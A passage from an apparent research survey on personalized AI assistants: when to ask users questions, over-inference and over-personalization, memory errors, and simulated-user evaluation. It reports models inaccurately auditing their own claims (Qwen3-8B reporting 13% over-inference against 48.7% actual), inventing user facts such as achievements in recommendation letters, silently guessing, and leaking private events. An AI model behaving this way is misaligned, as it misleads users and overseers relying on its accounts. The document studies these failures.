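Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with about 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without those examples it satisfied 49.5%, about the same as a system that always asked. Some of REVOIR's lead therefore came from information about other users, as CAPE's did. Language models played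 all the users in the test. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it allows a good follow-up.

What the assistant asks should also depend on why it is uncertain. *Vision* (2026), a paper on proactive assistants, uses window blinds as an example. If the assistant is relying on what most people do, it might ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in afternoon sun. If it knows the user's habit but not the current situation, it might ask whether they are working at the screen. If the user has no fixed preference, the assistant could simply choose the option that is easiest to reverse.

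### Why trying to personalize can do worse than a generic response

Li and colleagues built PrefDisco to test whether models could discover preferences when told to. They took 100 problems from each of ten existing test sets, ranging from competition mathematics to social situations. They paired each problem with ten invented people, each with a hidden preference profile, making 10,000 cases.

The 21 models came from the GPT, o-series, Gemini and Claude families of 2024 and 2025. Each model answered first from the problem alone, then with instructions to ask about the user's preferences for up to five turns, and finally with the full profile in the prompt.

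In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), the response after questioning fitted the user's profile worse than the generic response did. The paper's abstract calls these combinations "personalization attempts", which is easy to misread as single conversations. Each combination's result is an average over many conversations, so the share of single conversations that went badly could be well above or below 29%.

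The count also includes both trivial and serious losses. On the scale from 0 for the generic response to 100 for the oracle, o3-mini scored −0.1 on social situations, while o3 scored −50.4 on logic problems. Sixteen of the 61 negative scores were within five points of zero, and some of those could be due to chance. The highest score was 40.3, so no model closed half the gap to the oracle on any task. Only five of the 21 models, including Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, beat their own generic responses on all ten tasks.

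Li and colleagues attribute much of the failure to models asking too few questions. The models asked about 1.5 questions on average, and asking more correlated with better alignment (0.445). That correlation doesn't show that extra questions would have helped, however. When the researchers made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved alignment on social tasks but worsened it on mathematics and science.

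The models also had no data on what other people want, and in the CAPE experiment such data helped more than questions did. A developer who has this data should replace the generic response in the rule with one based on the population average. This makes asking a question harder to justify.

Personalizing also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems when they ignored the user, 61.8% when they had the full profile and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two-thirds of the loss therefore occurred even when the models didn't need to ask. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that heavy training on mathematics ties models to a few ways of solving a problem, and that they do worse when a user needs a different one. A "matching" response isn't worth 1 if adapting it to the user made the answer wrong.

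For the profiles, a language model decided which criteria were relevant to each problem. Three people checked a sample of 20 cases. Their agreement was moderate, and the paper reports 61.5% accuracy against their majority vote, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Some responses may therefore have lost points on criteria that a real person in that situation wouldn't care about.

### Details that only the user can supply

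PrefDisco's figures shouldn't be read as describing current models. In October, *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven 2026 models on a related problem, with agents that operate a simulated iPhone. The phone has 26 apps and belongs to an invented user. The agent can read records of the user's 3,051 past activities and can message the user, who is played by another language model.

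Each of the 130 tasks leaves something out. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations. It can't find the time or the number of guests there, so it has to ask. Ning and colleagues call the first kind of detail inferable and the second ask-only. For ask-only details, the agent is in a cold start however long the user's history is.

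| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Ask-only details it asked about | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 0.15 |
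| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.21 |

Operating the phone was rarely the main difficulty. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but it often chose the wrong time or number of people. Tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that an agent could learn only by asking the user, and no agent asked about even half of these details.

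The researchers read through the failed tasks of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and sorted the personalization errors into four types:

| | The agent never notices that there is a choice | The agent notices but chooses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the user knows** | Silent default: it books a trip on the dates the app had already filled in | Silent guess: it takes "with friends" to mean at most four people and books a car too small for five |
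| **The history shows it** | Missed inference: it reserves a table without the bar seating this user usually picks at such places | Wrong inference: it records a run as the "usual morning workout", although the user has switched to cycling |

At least one of these errors appeared in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's 79 failures and 84% of Qwen3.8-27B's 96. Both models had a similar mix of error types. The researchers often found passages in Qwen's written reasoning that raised the option of asking and then justified a guess instead.

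Silent guesses and silent defaults need different remedies. An agent that guesses silently has at least identified the choice, so a rule for deciding whether to ask or guess could help. That rule can't prevent a silent default, because the agent never gets as far as comparing the options.

More history helped Qwen3.8-27B infer details about the user but made it less likely to ask when it needed to. It got 35% of inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant past events. But with the full history, it asked about only 21.2% of the details it could learn only by asking, down from 33.6% with no history. Knowing more about the user seems to have discouraged it from asking, even when the history didn't contain the answer. Agents did ask 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so they respond better to an obstacle on the screen than to missing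 information about the user.

The benchmark probably makes guessing look worse than it is in daily life. Where possible, the task writers took the details that an assistant could learn only by asking and made them differ from the app's default, so that accepting the default would fail. A real user who wants a table for two will often find that the app has already filled in "two".

### How much does it help to make agents ask?

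Ning and colleagues then added a step that required the agent to look for unresolved details and ask about them before using the phone.

| | Claude Sonnet 5, before | Claude Sonnet 5, after | Qwen3.8-27B, before | Qwen3.8-27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully correct | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details correct | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
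| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

A simple instruction fixed much of the problem but led to more needless questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, each additional successful task took about eight more messages. If a completed task is worth 1 to the user and a failed one 0, the instruction is worth using when the inconvenience of a message is below about 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5, or about 0.15 for Qwen3.8-27B. These limits would be higher for tasks where a mistake does real damage, such as paying the wrong person.

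Other researchers have trained models to ask. STaR-GATE (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) simulates conversations and trains on those that make an ideal response more likely, where the ideal response comes from a model given the user's preferences. CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards replies for how well the simulated conversation goes afterwards, including whether it completes the task efficiently. CollabLLM scored low in the CAPE experiment, so this training doesn't automatically produce good questions about preferences.

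In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) reward a model for recovering what a request left out. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, remove between 1 and 15 details, and rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. The model, Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of missing details it recovered.

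When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of missing details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

Training helped less with deciding when to stop asking questions. When the trained models could choose how long to continue, they generally asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when the number was fixed. Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't help with impatient users either. The reward included no penalty for taking up the user's time, so it didn't directly teach the models when a question was worth asking.

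### Do questions tire people?

A long sign-up like the one at MovieLens drives some people away, which supports the usual objection that users don't want to be interrogated. A few well-chosen questions may not have that effect.

Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 people try to recreate pictures with the trained and untrained models, over 456 rounds. The assistant asked questions until the participant stopped it or it reached the limit of 15. With the trained model, people produced pictures closer to the target, answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534.

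The trained model's dialogues had fewer questions but were longer on average, at 267 words instead of 195, because each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. The researchers suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had conveyed enough, but the longer questions could also have put them off. Participants could see the target picture throughout, and someone who hasn't decided what they want may find questions much harder to answer.

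In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the burden more directly. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. These people rated the extra effort at 2.8 out of 7 on average. They were also slightly more satisfied than those who got no questions (5.3 against 4.9) and felt better understood.

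That is decent evidence against the objection when an assistant asks two relevant questions about a decision that takes several minutes. We can't infer much from it about an assistant that asks two questions before answering every trivial request, and paid participants are less free to leave than ordinary users.

The study found a different cost. Two of each participant's three responses broke one of the stated requirements. For example, a user with a one-week deadline might say they wanted to install the lock themselves, and the assistant would recommend a self-installed lock that took two weeks to arrive. People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the responses, 55 seconds on average instead of 81, and accepted more of them unchanged:

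| Responses accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 61% | 76% |
| Responses that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose by similar amounts for good and bad responses, so the questions seem to have made people readier to accept any response rather than worse at telling good from bad. People accepted 60% of faulty responses when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. People who were asked questions always got responses that reflected their answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting such a response.

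If users check a response less after answering a question, asking makes any remaining mistakes more likely to go uncorrected. The decision rule doesn't account for this, because it assigns each question a fixed penalty and assumes that users will correct mistakes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should do extra checks on the parts of a response that it asked about.

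## How do wrong inferences about a user show in the assistant's behaviour?

An assistant can misjudge a user in two ways. Over-inference is asserting something about the user that the evidence does not support. Over-personalization is using information about the user where it is irrelevant or unwelcome, or giving it too much weight, even if the information is true.

An assistant might over-infer when writing a dating profile for a user who has mentioned that they work as a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and have a cat that knocked over their coffee. It might write that the user wants to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure, although the user has never said what they want in a partner.

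In one example of over-personalization, a user tells the assistant that they like music with a strong rhythm, and later asks for something to help them fall asleep. The assistant suggests fast, rhythmic tracks. Its record of the user's taste is accurate, so correcting that record wouldn't help.

In iPrefBench, models silently inferred more about users than the evidence supported and acted on those guesses, for example by booking a car that was too small. In PrefDisco, some of the accuracy loss occurred even when the model knew the user's true profile, so wrong inferences did not cause all of it.

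### How much do models invent about a user?

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures over-inference with a benchmark called MirageBench. It has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as occupation, hobbies and living situation. The model receives only three statements from each user, which typically reveal a job and a hobby or two. It then carries out six tasks for each user, under instructions to be specific and personalized.

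Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out every claim about the user in the responses and sorted the claims into four categories:

- **Grounded:** the claim restates what the user said. A user who described a climbing trip enjoys climbing.
- **Reasonable:** the claim goes one common-sense step further. A user still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- **Stereotype:** the claim relies on the user's job or group. A software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design.
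- **Fabricated:** the claim has no basis in the evidence, like the line about wanting an adventurous partner.

Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference. The judge used only the three statements to choose a category, so an unsupported claim counts even if it matches the persona's hidden profile. A human annotator who labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. The agreement is good, but it comes from one annotator, and it is hard to separate reasonable inferences from stereotypes when the evidence is weak, such as one late night as evidence that someone is a night owl.

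The researchers tested 12 models, which produced 143,616 claims. The share of over-inferred claims ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. On average, 31.1% of a model's claims were fabricated and 10.5% were stereotypes, so the models mostly invented details that had nothing to do with the user's job or group. The task made a larger difference than the model:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
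|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

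The highest figure is 59% in the paper's summary but 57.8% in its table. A chalk bag as a climber's birthday gift follows from what the user said, but none of the three statements describes the user's furniture.

A third of the personas fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another third go against one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds. The rest are neutral. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for stereotypical personas, 43.9% for neutral ones and 37.0% for counter-stereotypical ones. Every model over-inferred more about stereotypical personas than about counter-stereotypical ones.

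This doesn't mean that models serve unusual users better. The kindergarten teacher's own statements contradict the stereotype, which makes it harder for a model to rely on it. The rate also counts unsupported claims whether they are true or false, and a stereotyped claim about the nurse is more likely to be right by chance than one about the teacher.

### Do the tasks invite invention?

The obvious objection to MirageBench is that several tasks require the model to make things up. In the apartment prompt, the user asks what the model *thinks* their home looks like, and the letter has to be "convincing", which means describing achievements. The judge counts "your apartment probably has a modern design" as a stereotype despite the "probably", even though a user who asked for a guess hasn't been misled by it.

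The scoring is also strict in that the judge does not treat the request itself as evidence. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they are planning a weekend trip counts as over-inference. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rates an upper bound for tasks that presuppose a lot.

The objection explains only part of the result. Leaving out the apartment, the letter and the question about stress lowers the overall rate from 41.8% to about 32%. Even for the birthday gift, where the model could have kept to the user's stated interests, more than a quarter of the claims were unsupported. Invented achievements in a letter are a problem even if the task makes them likely, because someone else will read them as true. The model could have asked what the user had achieved or left blanks.

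When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer from the three statements, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Sun and colleagues call the contrast with the main results a form of "behavioral dishonesty", since the models can identify unwarranted inferences but make them anyway. That reads too much into the result, because the creative tasks call for invented details and a list of inferences doesn't. A model may be able to identify those details as guesses and still include them to do what the user asked. The result suggests that a system should write its notes about a user in a separate step, instead of extracting them from its creative responses.

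### Why do irrelevant preferences leak into answers?

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studies the second failure, in which the preference is real but may not belong in the response. Its benchmark, RPEval, pairs an everyday request with a stored preference. The model must choose whether to ignore the preference, use it to support a broader response, or let it dominate.

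The researchers generated requests and then wrote preferences to fit each of the three labels. People checked a sample, with 92% initial agreement, to produce a final test set of 953 cases. In a harder version, the model sees several preferences at once and has to classify each one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, and the last column counts a case only if the model classified every preference correctly.

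| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate | Several preferences, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 2 |

The models did this badly even though they were instructed to judge whether each memory applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results from four models don't establish a trend. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the small Qwen model did worst of all with a single preference. Most of the models in MirageBench are also newer than these four.

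An irrelevant preference can begin to affect an answer when the memory system retrieves notes whose meaning resembles the request. For example, "Likes music with a strong rhythm" resembles a request for sleep audio because both concern sound. Feng and colleagues found that similarity alone doesn't filter out irrelevant notes.

Second, once in the prompt, the note makes related words more likely in the response. The researchers call this attraction bias. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant preferences in the prompt raised the probability of words such as "reunion" and "lively", which pushed the response towards a party.

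The models seem to misjudge relevance as well as copy words. Attraction bias plausibly explains how the wording drifts, but in the classification test the model writes no recommendation and still fails to label irrelevant preferences as irrelevant.

The researchers' remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers how a user with a given intention would have phrased the request. If $i$ is the intention, $q$ the request and $m$ the memory, then

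$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

Suppose the memory alone suggests a 60% chance that the user wants rhythmic music. Someone who wanted that might ask for "something to help me sleep" 5% of the time, while someone who wanted calm audio might do so 50% of the time. The probability that the user wants rhythmic music then falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.13$$

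RP-Reasoner uses rankings instead of calculating these probabilities. A language model ranks the possible intentions by how well they explain the request and again by how well they fit the memory, and the method picks the one with the best combined rank. Ranking loses information about how strong the evidence is. In the sleep example, each intention comes first in one ranking and second in the other, so the method would choose at random.

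RP-Reasoner still did better than ordinary prompting. On RPEval, it raised the share of cases with every preference handled correctly from 1% to 24%. On a set of failures from a commercial assistant, it got 73% of cases entirely right, compared with 48% for the plain prompt. Just reminding the model to judge whether memories applied reduced the score to 13%, perhaps because the reminder drew more attention to them. The researchers chose these cases because they were failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often RP-Reasoner would drop a preference that the user wanted it to use.

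### How well do models hold back?

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) tested restraint over much longer histories. It started from anonymized records of over a million interactions on Meta's social media, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. A privacy process had pooled groups of about ten similar people and resampled their activity, so none of the 200 resulting users is a real person. GPT-5.5 then generated a personality, messages, chatbot conversations and a calendar for each user. The researchers also added sensitive events, such as a divorce or a miscarriage.

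A good response sometimes has to leave out something true about the user, such as an interest in facial surgery when recommending a hotel. The table gives scores out of 100 for models that read the full history, models that used a summary they had written, and a Claude model that searched the files. The last row, from a separate test, covers responses that should be personalized.

| Test | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, summary | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary | Claude Opus 4.8, search |
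|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question that needs no personalization | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 87.3 |
| Keeping a private event out of the answer | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| Personal context is awkward or the user has ruled it out | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 83.4 |
| Not returning to one preference in every answer | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 | 80.5 |
| Response that should be personalized | 46.6 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 | 48.9 |

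Jiang and colleagues propose an "over-personalization tax": models that use personal context better may also overuse it. GPT-5.5 fits this idea, since its summary made it better at personalizing but worse on all four tests of restraint. Gemini is an exception, since its summary improved every score in the table. A developer therefore can't assume that adding memory always does the same harm, or that a memory format that suits one model will suit another.

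Gemini seems to benefit from the summary because it sees private events less directly. In the second test, it revealed private information in 36.6% of responses with the full history and 6.5% with the summary. Adding 40 sensitive posts to the summary lowered its average restraint score by 5.5 points, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed the score by less than one point, so the extra length alone does not explain the drop.

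The researchers also gave each model the other's summaries. GPT-5.5 then showed less restraint, and Gemini showed more. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of both changes, but their direction suggests that Gemini's improvement didn't come from writing unusually discreet summaries.

Restraint can also mean sending no message. GPT-5.5 scored between 42 and 48 on staying silent when it had no good reason to contact the user, while the Gemini and Claude models scored between 79 and 89. But no system scored above 13 on warning users about a likely mistake, such as buying a train ticket to the wrong airport. An assistant that rarely messages users will do well on tests of staying silent, so those scores are meaningful only alongside tests where it should have sent a message.

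### Do automated judges notice these errors?

Language models did most of the scoring in these experiments. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges can tell when a response misuses information about a user. In one scenario, a user first wants online-only options and later says they prefer a hybrid arrangement. One response follows the new preference, and another still follows the old one.

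There are 403 scenarios like this, each with a correct response and one that contains a deliberate error of one of nine types. The judge reads the conversation, which averages 27 turns, and a single response, and classifies the response as using the user's information correctly, too little or too much. The table shows how often four of the judges detected errors relevant to over-inference and over-personalization, and how often they wrongly flagged correct responses.

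| Judge | Unsupported inference | Irrelevant information | Preference used outside its scope | True preference given too much weight | Correct response flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.7% | 78.1% | 70.5% | 42.6% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 86.0% | 76.6% | 63.6% | 27.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 25.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 2.5% |

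The judges were much better at spotting an unsupported claim than at spotting a true preference that had too much influence on the response. An unsupported claim is often visible in the response itself, and judges still recognized 74.9% of these errors when they couldn't see the conversation. To notice that a preference has too much influence, a judge has to know how much it should have had.

People also had trouble recognizing over-personalization. On a shared set of 40 such errors, two human annotators recognized 62.5% and 50.0%, while Kimi K2.5 recognized 70.0%. But when a response failed to use relevant information, the annotators recognized 94.4% of the errors, compared with 63.9% for the best of the four judges. With so few cases and annotators, it's possible either that people overlook excessive personalization or that they don't object to some of what the benchmark counts as excessive.

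Judges also labelled 26.6% of responses that underused the user's information as overusing it. A developer who trusted those verdicts would make the assistant more cautious when it should use its memory more. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation barely helped, but judges picked the better response 89.0% of the time when they saw both responses side by side.

This doesn't invalidate the scores from RPEval and PersonaMem-v3, because their judges had more help, such as the intended use of a preference or a list of what the response should leave out. PersEvalBench is a better guide to deployment, where nobody has written down the right answer in advance.

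### How does an early error persist?

An assistant with memory can keep using a wrong guess about a user after the conversation ends. Suppose a user asks for a lentil recipe, and the assistant is 60% sure they are vegetarian. It stores "vegetarian" without the 60%, so in the next conversation the note looks like something the user said. From this note it concludes, with 70% confidence, that the user avoids leather, and stores that as well. The chance that both notes are right is 42%, but the profile now appears to contain two facts. If the assistant recommends only vegetarian recipes from then on, it can't learn from the user's choices among them that the user eats meat.

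In a small pilot on how inferences build up, Sun and colleagues simulated eight rounds of conversation for two personas and had each model update its notes after every round. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the last, and Claude Opus 4.6's grew from 15.5 to 104.5. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed 0.4% to 5% of them per round. GPT-5.4 nano ended with 15, about as many as it started with, because it replaced most of its notes each time.

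The growth in the number of attributes is expected, since the personas kept providing information and the instructions told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The number also doesn't show how many attributes were wrong. More worryingly, the researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because of a later contradiction, although the instructions allowed it. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for the first time in round 7. The test used two personas, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

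An assistant can also act on a preference the user no longer has. In PersonaMem-v3, users had short-term interests, such as planning a cruise, which then expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 51.4% of cases with Mem0, a commercial product that stores short facts and retrieves those that resemble the request, and in 25.7% with a running summary. An old note about cruises still resembles a question about holidays, so Mem0 keeps retrieving it.

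A stored profile might also make an assistant agree with the user more, a tendency known as sycophancy, but there is little direct evidence about profiles the assistant has inferred. Sun and colleagues cite *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that compressing conversations into memory can preserve misconceptions while dropping the context that clarified them, and that this increases sycophancy. This finding is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show whether a wrongly inferred political view, for example, would make a model argue for that view. Jiang and colleagues list sycophancy as a form of over-personalization, but none of their tests of restraint measures it.

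### Can a model audit its own claims?

A simple safeguard would be to have the model check its claims before storing them. In MirageBench, each model classified the claims in its own responses using the same four categories as the judge. For some of the models, the table compares the over-inference rate based on the model's own classifications with the rate based on the judge's.

| Model | Rate in the model's own audit | Rate according to the judge |
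|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Qwen3-8B had the lowest reported rate of over-inference but the highest actual rate. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so models with lower reported rates tended to have higher actual rates. The uncertainty interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, and leaving out Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini weakens the correlation to about −0.33. This evidence is too weak to show that a low reported rate is a bad sign in general. It is clearly not a good reason to choose a model, though, since the reported rate depends heavily on how strictly the model labels its claims.

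Audits seem more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues checked whether each model's audit gave higher rates to its responses with above-median over-inference. The audit correctly ranks a pair of responses, one from above the median and one from below, 58% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Qwen3.6-plus, where chance would be 50%.

Part of the audit's success may come from recognizing the task. Apartment descriptions contain more over-inference than gift suggestions, so an audit that was only stricter about apartments would score above chance. The test also ranks whole responses, so it doesn't show whether a model can identify which claim to delete. An audit could help select responses for a closer check, but it isn't reliable enough to approve what goes into memory.

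Sun and colleagues recommend recording whether the user stated each note, the model inferred it from specific evidence, or the model generated it without evidence. The assistant could then treat an unsupported note as a hypothesis. In the vegetarian example, the note would link to one lentil recipe, so the user or a later model could check how weak the evidence was.

### What happens when users can see and edit the profile?

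Another approach is to show users what the model has inferred, since they know more about themselves than any judge does. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that displays its estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status. Simple classifiers derive these estimates from the internal activity of the language model, Llama 2 Chat 13B. When a user sets an attribute, TalkTuner shifts the model's internal activity in the corresponding direction and regenerates the response.

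The researchers tested these controls on 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 compared responses produced under opposite settings and correctly identified which was which in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some changes were troubling. With socio-economic status set to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses and could see that the chatbot had taken him for a woman. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, which she found sad.

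Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (average rating 6.1 out of 7) and valued being able to correct them. But some found it uncomfortable to learn that the chatbot was assessing them, and seeing stereotyped answers often reduced participants' trust. Lower trust may be appropriate if the answers are worse. Most of the participants were students or researchers, so other users might react differently. The panel covers only four demographic attributes, so it would not show that the chatbot had wrongly inferred that someone likes long answers.

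Products with memory store notes in words, which are easier to display, but users can correct a note only if they know it exists. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries in the study without a detected command from the user. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), the figure was 95% of 7,051 memory updates. An automatic entry may accurately repeat something the user said, but the user may never have checked it.

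Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted a way to correct inaccurate memories and found it especially hard to manage information they had never given but the model had inferred. The interface in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) addresses this by showing each inference with the messages that led to it.

A correction also has to last. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, a user could pin an attribute so that it stayed fixed. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, a participant said the chatbot understood a correction immediately but later forgot it. Even after the assistant changes its reply, the error can return if the old note remains in memory or the system can make the same inference again from the same messages.

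Google acknowledges both failures in Personal Intelligence, a Gemini feature that draws on a user's emails, photos and other data. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini may infer that the parent loves golf, when they actually go there because they love their son. Google suggests telling Gemini, "I don't like golf." Such a correction could fix this over-inference if the user notices it.

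MediaPost reports that Google also describes "tunnel vision", in which Gemini relies too heavily on a personal detail. The example is a user who loves coffee shops and asks for help planning a trip to Australia. To correct Gemini, this user would have to explain how much coffee shops should matter on this trip, because saying "I don't like coffee shops" would be false. Models did poorly on this kind of judgement in RPEval. According to Mexico Business News' *Google Launches Gemini Personal Intelligence*, Google asks users to give a thumbs-down when Gemini over-personalizes. A thumbs-down shows that something was wrong with the response, but not whether Gemini should forget the preference or use it less.

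## Do results from simulated users hold for real people?

Researchers use simulated users mainly because they are cheap. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that simulation lets researchers test a system without collecting much data from real users, and Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that simulated feedback is 50 times cheaper than feedback from paid crowdworkers. Researchers also assign each simulated user's profile, so they can check whether a system inferred it correctly, which is impossible with a real person.

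The convenience of simulated users depends on fixing things that vary in real people, who can remain indifferent, change their minds or stop answering. PrefDisco's simulated users have a complete profile for each problem, and it doesn't change during the conversation. They answer every question truthfully and volunteer nothing. Li and colleagues chose this passive behaviour so that the results would depend on the model's questions and not on how talkative the user was. In FSPO, the researchers filled the gaps in the synthetic users' descriptions, so those users can't stay undecided.

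### What happened when people judged the responses?

FSPO and PReF both learned from simulated users, and their developers then tested them on people.

| | FSPO | PReF |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 people recruited online, evenly split across genders and continents | 28 volunteers (25 according to the appendix), all Harvard or MIT graduate students or postdocs, mostly in science and engineering |
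| What they supplied | Choices on 9 pairs of responses | Choices on 15 pairs of responses |
| What they then judged | Responses to 11 new questions | Responses to 15 new prompts |
| Comparison response | Llama 3.2 3B, or a model fine-tuned on FSPO's synthetic responses | GPT-4o |
| Win rate | 68.2% ± 1.9 against Llama, 72.3% ± 1.3 against the fine-tuned model | 67%, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6% |

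FSPO's headline figure of 70% is the average of its two win rates. Its reported margins are much narrower than PReF's, probably because they leave out differences between people. Fifty people answering 11 questions make 550 choices. If those choices were independent, the standard error would be about 2 points, close to the margin reported against Llama. But someone who likes one personalized response will often like the next one too. PReF's interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, so it seems to account for this. If FSPO's participants varied as much as PReF's, the 95% interval around 68.2% would run from about 61% to 75%, which would still show a clear preference for FSPO's responses.

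Both methods did worse with people than with simulated users. With simulated users, FSPO won 82.6% of comparisons and PReF won 83% after ten answers. With people, each method's lead over 50% was about half as large. Some of that drop may come from changes to the comparison, since in the tests with people PReF faced a different opponent and Llama was prompted to match FSPO's length and format.

### Was it personalization that people liked?

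Singh and colleagues kept both responses to about 250 words, in plain paragraphs with the same number of suggestions, so participants weren't just choosing the longer response or the one with bullet points.

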